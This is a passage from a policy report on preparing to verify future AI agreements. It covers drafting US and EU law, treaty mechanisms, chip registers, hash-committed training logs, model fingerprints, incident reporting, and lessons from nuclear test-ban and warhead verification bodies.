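A weaker version would only require the agency to make plans. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require a plan for Congress that includes proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware, according to the U.S. Senate text. Such a requirement is easy to vote for, but Congress would have to legislate again before anyone could install a device. Another of the June committee bills, on measuring data centres' energy and water use, could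 be more useful. It passed 34 to 1, and although it does not seem to have been written with verification in mind, it could improve the power readings that analog sensors need.

Political opposition grows sharply once equipment goes inside private buildings. Owners will say that it leaks secrets and slows their machines, and they may sue. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that most businesses must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker when officials demand to inspect their records, and a court could treat a permanent sensor as a far more intrusive search. A right to a quick hearing before installation would make the clause much safer from legal challenge. A more common problem is that the agency never tests any methods. To prevent this, drafters can let any inventor submit a method and require the agency to answer within six months.

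### Protecting companies that coordinate

Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to delay their products. Prosecutors can bring charges over such an agreement, and customers can sue for three times their losses. A company's lawyers may therefore forbid even discussing a joint delay.

Existing antitrust protection is too narrow. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust concerns, and the June draft would have renewed it through 2035, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. But the 2015 law explicitly does not protect exchanges about "future competitive planning", which fairly describes telling a rival when your next model will be finished.

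A clause for pacing might protect companies from antitrust liability when they carry out a written agreement to delay or limit AI development, if the agency has approved and published the text and the Justice Department has not objected within 30 days. It would not cover anything they say about prices, customers or wages. The Defense Production Act has a comparable procedure for voluntary agreements among competitors, which the government used in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic.

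Critics in both parties will call this a licence for a cartel, and they'll have a point, because a leading company gains if every company has to keep its current position. The clause could also fail because it is too narrow to reassure a cautious lawyer or because it doesn't bind European regulators. Companies that want something sooner can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a particular plan. That needs no legislation, but customers could still sue.

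### Expiry dates, and deadlines that work like them

An expiry date usually wins a bill more votes. A legislator who would never support a permanent power to enter data centres might accept one that ends in 2031 unless Congress renews it.

A power with an expiry date may lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The 2015 law on cyber threats expired at the end of September 2025 during a budget deadlock, and companies went without its protection for about six weeks until Congress reopened the government. A similar gap in an agreement with China would look like a breach. Drafters should therefore set early expiry dates for powers to halt work or enter sites, and late ones or none for record-keeping rules and protections that another party relies on.

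A deadline can also end a duty. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan observes that such a rule constrains companies least when the evaluator is most overloaded. If CAISI can finish three evaluations in time and companies submit five models, two can be released untested, so a company with something to hide benefits most from submitting when the queue is longest.

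Khan suggests a limited extension instead. Congress went much further in a 1984 hazardous waste law, which banned wastes from landfills if the EPA failed to set treatment standards for them by certain dates. This gave the companies that produced the wastes good reason to want the agency to finish. A similar default for AI models would let an underfunded evaluator stop the whole industry by accident. A single 60-day extension, after which a named official must decide in public, would be a better compromise.

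### The American bills of late 2026

On 4 December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious proposals then before Congress. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main power | Who tests | Room for a new verification tool |
|---|---|---|---|
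| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Blocking dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Some: testers could use it, but there is little binding for it to check |
| MONITOR Act | Approving advanced models before release | Independent organisations | Some: approval could depend on its results, but only for models due for release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Setting safety standards, blocking releases and limiting the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside the companies | Most: limits on growth need something to measure them |

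The last column is an inference from the powers that Hashim and colleagues describe. The SAFE draft would let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". A limit on inputs doesn't depend on how they are measured, so evaluators could begin with the companies' accounts and switch to network taps when the taps are ready. It also covers internal use, whereas approval before release would miss a model that a company keeps to itself for AI research.

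Hashim and colleagues mention no power to install monitoring equipment in any of the three. An advocate with only one request to make should ask soon for the clause on accepting new methods. Don Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the SAFE text. Any bill that fails to pass before the present Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced, which would be a convenient time to change its text.

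Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, after the year in which leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have automated AI research. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up its testing programme and would fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. But an agency that must judge models before it has hired anyone who can test them will have to guess. A staggered start would be better than either, with reports due after 90 days, approval of verification methods after six months, and full safety standards after 18 months.

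Only the Commerce Secretary's authority to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately. For a year and a half, the government could therefore stop a model without the routine tests that would show whether it should. Legislators understandably want the power to halt models after an accident, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported one such bill in July. But it would be safer to give the government powers to gather information first and powers to coerce last. The July version of the FRONTIER Act at least required a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before a full suspension, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), although a provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination.

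Supporters of a federal AI law now have to concede less on state regulation than they did in June. The June draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that this made an otherwise good draft worse than no law. The July FRONTIER Act would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients. None of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws, but they could easily fail. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little consensus and a president opposed to regulation. The December proposals have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE draft.

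### How the European law compares

The EU had to rework its AI Act in a hurry to cover generative models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and the final 2024 text is more adaptable as a result. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The European Commission can change that threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. A company can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to dangerous models below the threshold.

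When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools". Those words could cover a testing tool that nobody has invented yet. They probably don't cover a sensor on a data centre's power supply, because the access is to a model, not a building. The act also exempts military and national security uses, so the EU couldn't use it to check what a government is doing.

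### Treaties that can change without being renegotiated

Governments have the same drafting problem, and each party to a treaty must normally ratify any change to it. A framework treaty reduces this work by setting out the goals and creating regular meetings, while leaving the numbers to a protocol or technical annexes that the parties can change more easily. An AI treaty could put the duty to run only declared work in the main text, and the approved devices, sampling rates and error margins in an annex.

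The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the best-tested procedure for tightening rules as technology improves.

1. At least every four years, expert panels report on the science, the available substitutes and their cost.
2. Any party may propose an "adjustment", a new limit or date for a chemical already on the list, six months before a meeting.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
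4. About six months after formal notice, the new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it. Nobody has to ratify anything.

The Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. Industry found substitutes sooner than expected, so in 1990 the parties agreed to end use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The 1990 adjustment took about eight months to bind all parties. At the same meeting, the parties added new chemicals to the protocol through a formal amendment, which took more than two years to enter into force and bound only the countries that ratified it.

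In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up the American schedule whenever the parties speed up the protocol's, so Congress doesn't have to vote each time. This requirement matters because American courts won't necessarily enforce decisions a treaty's members make at a meeting. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat the parties' decisions on exemptions for a pesticide as binding American law.

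The Montreal Protocol is a weaker precedent for an agreement between two rivals. Neither rival could outvote the other, so an adjustment procedure would save the time spent on ratification but couldn't overcome a refusal. The procedure would also have to be faster than Montreal's, which takes a year because it requires six months' notice before a meeting and six months' delay after it. CFC makers could sell substitutes for CFCs, but AI companies would have little to sell in place of a model they had agreed not to train.

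Drafters who want wording that outlasts a particular device can look to the 1972 arms control agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification". The phrase chiefly meant satellites, but the agreements didn't name them, so later and much better satellites needed no new permission. An AI treaty would need a different phrase, such as "agreed technical means", because equipment inside a rival's data centre can't operate without the rival's consent.

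A provisional application clause lets governments follow some or all of a treaty after signing it and before ratifying it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Governments have become warier of these clauses since 2014, when arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which it had signed but never ratified. They would more readily accept a clause limited to sharing data and jointly testing equipment.

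A treaty's entry-into-force rule determines how many governments must ratify it before it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and it took effect in under 16 months. The 1996 nuclear test ban requires ratification by all 44 states it lists and has still not taken effect. An AI treaty could base its threshold on shares of the world's AI computing power. Drafters should set the threshold high enough that neither main rival is bound without the other, but low enough that no third country can delay the treaty's entry into force.

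### Testing a draft

A good hook names a function rather than a device, someone can use it, and it can be undone. Suppose a senator's staff propose that by 2029 every data centre with more than 10,000 AI chips must install a network tap approved by CAISI. This proposal fails all three tests. If power sensors turn out to work better, owners will still have to buy taps. Nobody at CAISI has the job of testing taps or the money to do it, and the office's change of name would already give lawyers grounds for a dispute. If an attacker learns to steal secrets through the taps, owners will have to leave them running until Congress acts.

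The staff could instead draft a bill requiring operators of large data centres to show, by any method the Commerce Secretary has approved, that they ran only the work they declared. A named official would have a testing budget and six months to rule on each proposed method. Approval would end after three years, or immediately if someone found a way to defeat the method. The owner could then remove the equipment, and the agency would delete the data it no longer needed. Congress could pass this version in 2027, and it would still be usable if network taps never worked.

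## Records and data formats to start keeping now

South Africa announced in 1993 that it had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Inspectors could check how much bomb material it had made largely because its enrichment plant had kept its operating records. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, but chemical analysis of samples pointed to several extractions.

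A chip used last year for a secret training run looks the same as one used to serve customers. Once someone overwrites the disks, only a record made at the time can show the difference. If nobody records how chips are used in 2027, that record can't be made in 2029, whereas governments could still pass a law or hire inspectors then.

### Chip registers

A chip register lists the serial number, type, owner and location of every advanced AI chip, and the date of each change. Inspectors would need it to look for hidden data centres. If a country has bought 2 million chips and inspectors can find only 1.9 million in declared buildings, they know to ask about the other 100,000.

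Outsiders can already estimate total AI chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes doing so from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage, because the public data are fragmented. But these estimates don't show where individual chips are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts sales up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Its guess, based on typical installation times, is that 16 million of these were running. The other 4 million were presumably in transit or waiting for a building, but without a register, nobody outside the trade could tell a chip in a warehouse from a smuggled one.

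Congress is close to requiring part of a register through the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over 50 years. The final text had not yet appeared.

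The act would let the Commerce Department choose how exporters show where their chips are: inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. For location signals, a server usually sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. That is often enough to identify the region, but it does not show what the chip is computing.

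The Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't comment, but the company's actions support his account. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. A year later, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make foreign "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI chips, use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. This is good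 evidence that location checks work on cooperative customers, but little evidence of whether they would work on a state that wants to defeat them.

The Chip Security Act's deadlines are slow. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, writes as a layman but quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. Commerce would have a year to require a basic mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might not arrive until about four years after enactment. The inspections are "periodic", which could give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors come. The clause most useful to a later treaty allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user, but does not require it. If it is too late to make the record mandatory, advocates can still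 press Commerce to keep one, which would take far less goodwill than a new law.

Even a complete export register would omit chips that never leave the United States. The country has about 75% of the computing performance in a public dataset of AI clusters, according to Tech Jack Solutions, though the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total. China would want the same information about chips in the United States as it gave about its own. China is also wary of American tracking, and in July 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. A register that the United States built to keep chips away from China would work poorly for an agreement with China unless somebody designs the format for both countries to use.

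### The arithmetic of delay

If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and nobody retires any, there will be eight times as many in three years. A register that starts now and records every new chip will then be missing only today's stock, or one eighth of the total. A register that starts a year from now will be missing twice as many chips, or a quarter. In general, if the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year and the register starts after *d* years, the share missing *t* years from now is *g*^*d* / *g*^*t*.

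The real stock grows faster than that. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate that the stock has multiplied by 3.3 a year since 2022, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 4.1. The estimate measures computing power, which is what matters for a hidden training run. The number of chips grows more slowly because newer chips are more powerful.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete. According to Epoch AI, a typical Nvidia chip probably lasts three to six years. The table shows how much of the world's working computing power a register would have missed three years from now.

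| Yearly growth | Chip life | Register begins now | Begins in one year | Begins in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Unlimited | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 2.7 times | Unlimited | 5% | 14% | 37% |
| 3.3 times | Unlimited | 3% | 9% | 30% |
| 3.3 times | Six years | 3% | 9% | 30% |
| 3.3 times | Three years | 0% | 7% | 28% |

The growth rate affects the missing share much more than chip life does, because most of the stock is always new. Faster growth makes the missing share smaller for any starting date, but it also means that each year of delay multiplies that share by more. Waiting a year triples it at a growth rate of 3.3 times a year and doubles it at 2 times.

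Even a small share of hidden chips can be dangerous. If growth has kept its pace, total sales by the end of 2026 will have reached the equivalent of about 66 million H100s. If owners hid only 1% of those, they would have 660,000, which at about 40% of peak speed could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under five days. The Biden administration's reporting rule would have covered a run of that size. After another year of delay, 1% would be about 2.2 million. The hidden share is the better measure if the parties worry about who is ahead, but the absolute amount is better if they worry about anyone building a particular dangerous system, especially as improved algorithms let the same chips do more.

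The last two rows of the table are also too optimistic about how a cheat would behave. Owners often retire working chips because electricity and cooling come to cost more than the chips can earn, as Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains. A government hiding a training run wouldn't mind that loss. Goedecke collects evidence that old chips keep working, including a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020. A register should therefore keep a chip listed until somebody has witnessed its destruction.

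A register started late could fill some of its gaps if owners had to declare the chips they already have. Honest owners would comply, so the chips still missing would disproportionately be the ones inspectors most want to find.

### Sealed commitments to training logs

A training log records which program a company's chips ran, on what data, for how long, and which model came out. Later checks would need these logs, whether they rerun a sample of the work or compare it with readings from network taps and power sensors. Companies won't hand their logs to rivals, but they can make cryptographic commitments, which make any later change to a log detectable without revealing its contents.

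1. The company writes its log for the day and adds a long random number, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents.
2. It runs the result through a hash function, which produces a short code, typically 64 characters.
3. It publishes the code, or sends it to several parties who don't trust each other, so that it can't change the date later.
4. Years afterwards, it shows the log and the random number to an agreed inspector, who recomputes the code. If anyone has altered a single character of the log, the codes won't match.

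The company can also reveal one entry without the rest. It hashes each entry, hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single code remains. It publishes only that code. To prove that an entry was in a log of a million, it gives the inspector the entry and about 20 other codes, which the inspector can use to recompute the published one.

A commitment proves that a log hasn't changed since the company committed to it, but the company can commit to a false log. It can also commit to two versions and later reveal the more flattering one, or delete the log and keep only a useless code. To make this harder, the parties can require one log per cluster per day and have each day's code incorporate the previous day's, so that nobody can insert or remove a day. They can also treat a missing log as a failure to show compliance. If the log has to account for every hour of every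 chip in the register, a company would have to falsely record a secret run as idle time or other work, and inspectors can compare that record with the electricity bill.

Starting early also makes lying harder. If a company first hashes its 2027 log in 2030, the log is little better evidence than the company's word, because by then the company knows what the agreement forbids and can alter the log to look compliant. If it commits to a hash of the log in 2027, then to lie it would have to guess which facts will matter and falsify them consistently with everything else it has recorded.

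Hash commitments are probably the least demanding thing an advocate can ask for, since one company could begin within weeks, with no law and no agreed format. But the codes become less secure as hash functions age. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 code, 22 years after the function was published. Companies should publish codes from two unrelated hash functions, and recommit to old logs with a newer function before either of the original two becomes weak.

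### Model fingerprints

If an agreement lets a company release a model only after testers have approved it, an inspector needs to know that the model in the data centre is the one they tested. The inspector can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Matching hashes show that the weights are identical, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. Companies often adjust their models, so the parties also need a looser fingerprint, such as the model's answers to a few thousand secret questions. A lightly modified copy should answer most of them as the original did. The parties would have to judge how similar the answers must be, and a company could retrain a model to disguise where it came from.

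Harack and colleagues list a registry of models and attested fingerprints among possible means of verification. A registry would also help with a waiting period like Anthropic's, which can't be checked unless somebody can prove when a model was finished.

Starting late does less harm with model fingerprints than with other records, provided companies keep the weights. Anyone with the weights can take a fingerprint in 2030, even by a method nobody has invented yet, though it won't prove that the model existed in 2027 unless the company published a hash that year. The urgent step is therefore to stop companies from deleting old models. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

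### Data-centre declarations

A declaration gives a data centre's location and owner, the number and type of its chips, its power supply, and its connections to the outside world. Inspectors can use it to learn where to go and what they should find there. Most of the world's clusters are missing from the best public dataset, so without declarations inspectors would first have to find them.

Inspectors could find large buildings later from archived satellite images. The layout inside is harder to recover, because a cable visible during construction may be under a floor a year later. The nuclear inspection system faced this problem after Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991. Governments had to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, until a 1992 rule change required them to submit it as soon as they decided to build. A similar rule for AI would require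 owners to file floor plans and cable routes before construction starts, or at least publish a hash of them.

Electricity readings also disappear unless somebody stores them. A power sensor installed in 2029 will be more useful if inspectors can compare its readings with those from several years of ordinary operation.

### Incident reports

An incident report should give the date, the model version, the task it was given, what it did, which safeguard failed and how staff found out. Laws that activate stronger powers after an incident depend on these reports, as does anyone trying to judge whether models are becoming safer. Reports should cover near misses too, because staff soon forget them and, unlike serious accidents, they may leave no other evidence.

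Companies should also record how much they used the model. If they report 12 incidents in a million tasks one year and 20 in ten million the next, the count has risen but the rate has fallen from 12 per million to 2.

Some places already require incident reports. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, gives them 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and its accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. IFP wants Congress to add a federal reporting requirement.

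The definitions differ, however, so the same event may count in one place and not in another. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting format with 29 fields in February 2025. Using it costs a company almost nothing, but two reports on similar events may have little in common because most of the fields are optional.

### How long a format takes

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) quotes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as saying that the ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management took four to five years, which he called far too long. At the same speed, a standard for training logs begun in January 2027 would be ready in 2031 or early 2032. A single national agency can move faster. NIST took about two years to produce its own AI risk framework after Congress asked for one. The times below are guesses.

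| Record | Time before the first useful records | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to training logs | Weeks | A company's lawyers |
| Model fingerprints | Weeks for exact hashes, a year for looser ones | Choosing and testing the questions |
| Incident reports | Months where no law exists | Agreeing on what counts |
| Chip register | Months for one maker's customers, one to two years by law | Rule-making and chips already sold |
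| Data-centre declarations | One to two years | Security objections from owners |
| An international standard for any of these | Four to five years | Consensus among countries |

Companies can start on the other rows without waiting for the last one. A company can keep its log in its own format, with a note explaining each field, and convert it when a standard arrives. AI systems are already good at this kind of tedious conversion, but they can't supply a field that the company never recorded, so the first thing to agree on is a short list of facts to keep. Two or three companies could probably settle that list in a few months and offer it to the standards bodies as a draft.

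### Raw facts, and who may see them

The safest way to prepare for an unknown tool is to record what happened and classify it later. Suppose a company reports only the share of its computing power that went to making models more capable. If the eventual agreement defines "more capable" differently, or limits something else, that figure is useless. If the company instead records each job's start and end times, number of chips, program, and input and output models, an inspector can work out the total operations in a training run, the share of computing power spent on research, or the number of days between finishing a model and using it to build the next. The same records would therefore fit well with an agreement that limits any of these.

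Storing snapshots of a training run is cheap compared with the training itself. A snapshot with everything needed to restart a run of a trillion-weight model takes up about 14 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing 100 snapshots costs about $340,000 a year, while training the model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The larger drawback of keeping raw records is the risk to secrecy, because the details that make them useful later also make them dangerous now. A list of jobs would show a rival which research ideas a company had tried and dropped. A map of every large cluster would be useful to saboteurs as well as inspectors. Companies also fear lawsuits, because a court can order them to hand over whatever they have kept, and a log of training data could help an author suing over copyright. Some companies will therefore want to delete more, unless the law limits what others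 may do with the records.

Governments could misuse the records too. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraints could centralise information and power, and they would limit verification to large-scale work. A register should likewise leave out small owners. Logs should record how much computing power went to serving customers, but not what the customers wrote. If personal data get into a log and someone has the right to have them deleted, the company can erase that entry and keep only its hash. The rest of the log will still match the published code.

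Commitments resolve much of this conflict, because the owner can keep the detailed records private and publish only their hashes. The United States and China could each keep a full chip register in the same format and exchange only the hashes until they reached an agreement. Each would then know that the other's register dated from before the negotiations, without having seen the addresses in it.

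The owner of a record can destroy it if no one else has a copy. A neutral custodian could hold an encrypted copy, with the key split so that neither the custodian nor the owner can read it alone. The copy would survive if the original burned in a fire or was destroyed deliberately, but the owner could still block an inspection by refusing to supply its half of the key.

The parties have to decide how much detail to keep in power readings before anyone knows how much a future tool will need. A sensor that stores a thousand readings a second produces about 126 gigabytes a year, and those readings can leak data from the chips. Storing one reading a minute takes only about 2 megabytes a year but would miss most of the differences between kinds of work. The owner could keep the detailed readings in locked storage that it controls, publish a daily hash of them, and give the regulator one reading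 a minute. If an attacker might steal the locked copy, as at a military site, the owner should keep only the coarse readings and accept that some later checks will be impossible there.

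## Standing bodies to set up before they are needed

Sealed logs and chip registers are useful only if somebody knows how to check them, and it takes years to assemble a team that can. Two nuclear projects began preparing such teams before any agreement called for them. One grew into a worldwide network that continuously monitors for nuclear explosions. The other developed methods for inspecting plutonium from dismantled warheads, but the inspections never took place.

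### Twenty years of preparation

From 1958, seismologists met occasionally in Geneva to discuss whether they could tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. After a meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that they wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. Getting one took three years. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976, and it first met 11 days later. American scientists attended that session, Soviet scientists joined within about a year, and China was sending experts by 1986.

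The group had to specify a network of seismic stations, the links for sending their data, and the centres that would analyse it. It began without a treaty, since the conference didn't start negotiating the test ban until 1994. It learned mainly by running tests on natural earthquakes, which provided new data every day. In a small trial in 1978, analysts read measurements off seismograms by eye and sent them by telex. In the first worldwide test, in 1984, participants exchanged the same kind of measurements. In 1991 the stations also sent the recordings themselves, to experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. A full-scale system with a single centre in Arlington started in January 1995 and ran for five years.

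Little of the early design survived. The group proposed several parallel data centres in 1987, tried them in 1991 and then settled on one. The system carried 3.1 megabytes a day in 1991, and its successor carries 36 gigabytes a day. The group's people changed less than its technology. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, was its scientific secretary for all 20 years.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) can be used to measure how well the group's test network fit the treaty's needs, something advocates usually have to guess. When the treaty was about to open for signature, 70 of the 170 seismic stations it called for were already running in the test. Those 70 were 53% of the 133 stations that had taken part. The fit was worst among the auxiliary stations because the group had used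 what was available, mostly in North America, Europe and Australia, while the treaty's drafters wanted even coverage of the globe.

Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the negotiators of 1994–96 took advantage of a political opportunity and drew heavily on the group's results. The three are insiders and may overrate their own work. But the group had taken eight years to run its first worldwide test and about ten more to run a full-scale one, so negotiators starting from nothing in 1994 could hardly have had a tested network to write into the treaty.

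In NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), Ringdal wrote that recruiting enough countries was harder and much slower than the group had expected, and that many joined only after another country offered money or technical help. He also advised planning how to evaluate a system before building it, and leaving the evaluation to experts who understand the system but don't run it.

### A monitoring system without a treaty

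The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It still isn't in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission within two months, and its staff started work in Vienna in March 1997. The staff took over the Arlington centre's software, and many members of the old group joined them or represented their governments on the Commission.

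According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Commission had certified 293 of the treaty's 321 monitoring stations and 14 of its 16 laboratories by the end of 2025. It had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts and a budget of $139.3 million. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts total budgets since 1997 at about $3.15 billion.

For that money, the signatories got a system that detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Data from 22 stations helped locate the first test, in 2006, to an area of 880 square kilometres. By the sixth, in 2017, 189 stations contributed and the area was down to 109 square kilometres, partly because the explosion was much larger. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so even the first estimate would have been precise enough to guide one.

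American intelligence would surely have noticed these explosions anyway, but the network lets every signatory get the same data, including governments that wouldn't trust American reports. About 2,000 people in 153 countries have access. The stations also supplied data after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, which gave governments other reasons to keep paying.

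Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the test-ban treaty and about a dozen in the 30 years since, according to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*. The treaty's monitoring network accounts for only a little of the drop, because the Soviet Union had already stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992.

Without the treaty, the Commission can't send inspectors anywhere, even though they might find traces of explosions too small for the network to detect reliably. The network reliably detects only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to NBC Namibia (2026). At the end of 2025 President Trump accused China and Russia of testing in secret, and the network can't rule out very small explosions.

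The inspectors have been preparing since 1997. The Commission employs 33 people in its inspection division and keeps a roster of about 240 trained stand-ins, most of whom have other jobs. It held full-scale field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The next was due in Sri Lanka in 2025, but the host withdrew. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it took place in Namibia in October and November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. The inspectors therefore went 12 years without a full rehearsal, while the analysts in Vienna worked on real signals every day.

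The Commission's finances are getting worse. Members had paid about 95% of their contributions by the end of 2024 but only 84% a year later, and the 2026 budget is no larger, although some stations need new equipment. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring. A body without a treaty can last for decades, but its members must choose every year to pay for it.

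### The warhead inspections that never happened

In September 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments wanted the agency to confirm that surplus plutonium from dismantled warheads never went back into weapons. But the plutonium's shape and exact composition were secret, so inspectors couldn't look inside the containers or see detailed measurements.

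The project's answer was an information barrier. Radiation detectors measure a sealed container, and electronics compare the results with agreed thresholds. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each of three questions: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. Lawyers also drafted a model agreement for the inspections. An AI inspector that reports only whether a company kept the rules would work on the same principle.

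In September 2002 the three parties announced that the work was complete and stopped. Neither government had submitted any secret material for inspection. Russian engineers demonstrated one of the devices in 2009, too late to affect the outcome.

The idea of the information barrier survived because the participants had published it. Britain and Norway built their own version in a project begun in 2007, and a larger partnership of countries has worked on similar methods since 2014. But the working teams broke up, and any new agreement would need fresh negotiations. The hardest problem also remained unsolved, because the host won't let inspectors take home a device that has measured a warhead, and inspectors can't easily trust a device that stays with the host. Rivals will have the same argument over any machine that reads AI companies' secrets.

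The seismologists had some advantages that the Trilateral Initiative lacked. They could practise on earthquakes, and other people wanted their data, whereas nobody else needed a plutonium detector with a red and a green light. Dozens of countries belonged to their group, so it could survive one or two losing interest. They were also lucky that political conditions became favourable in the 1990s. Otherwise, their 20 years of work might look like a waste too.

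Diplomats have found it hard to repeat the seismologists' success. By 2018 advocates were proposing a similar group for verifying nuclear disarmament, but in July 2025 the UN was still asking its members for their views, according to VERTIC (2025), a London organisation that studies verification. Advocates of such a group for AI should allow for years of diplomacy before the first meeting, or start with a few willing countries.

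### Four forms a body can take

The costs and lead times below are guesses for AI bodies, except that the figure for a full agency is the test-ban Commission's.

| Form | Yearly cost | Lead time | What it can do before any agreement | How its skills decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical working group of 30 to 50 experts with other jobs | $2–5 million | Months among willing countries, years through the UN | Agree on methods and formats, run joint trials | Slowly, while members do related work at home |
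| Test laboratory | $10–30 million, plus tens of millions for equipment | One to two years | Build tools, attack them, publish the results | Equipment dates within a few years, and companies hire the staff away |
| Reserve secretariat of 10 to 30 people, with a roster of inspectors | $3–10 million | Six months to a year | Write procedures, train inspectors, hold exercises | Quickly, unless exercises are frequent |
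| Full agency | $139 million | Several years, usually after a treaty or statute | Monitor members that consent | Slowly in daily work, quickly in powers it can't use |

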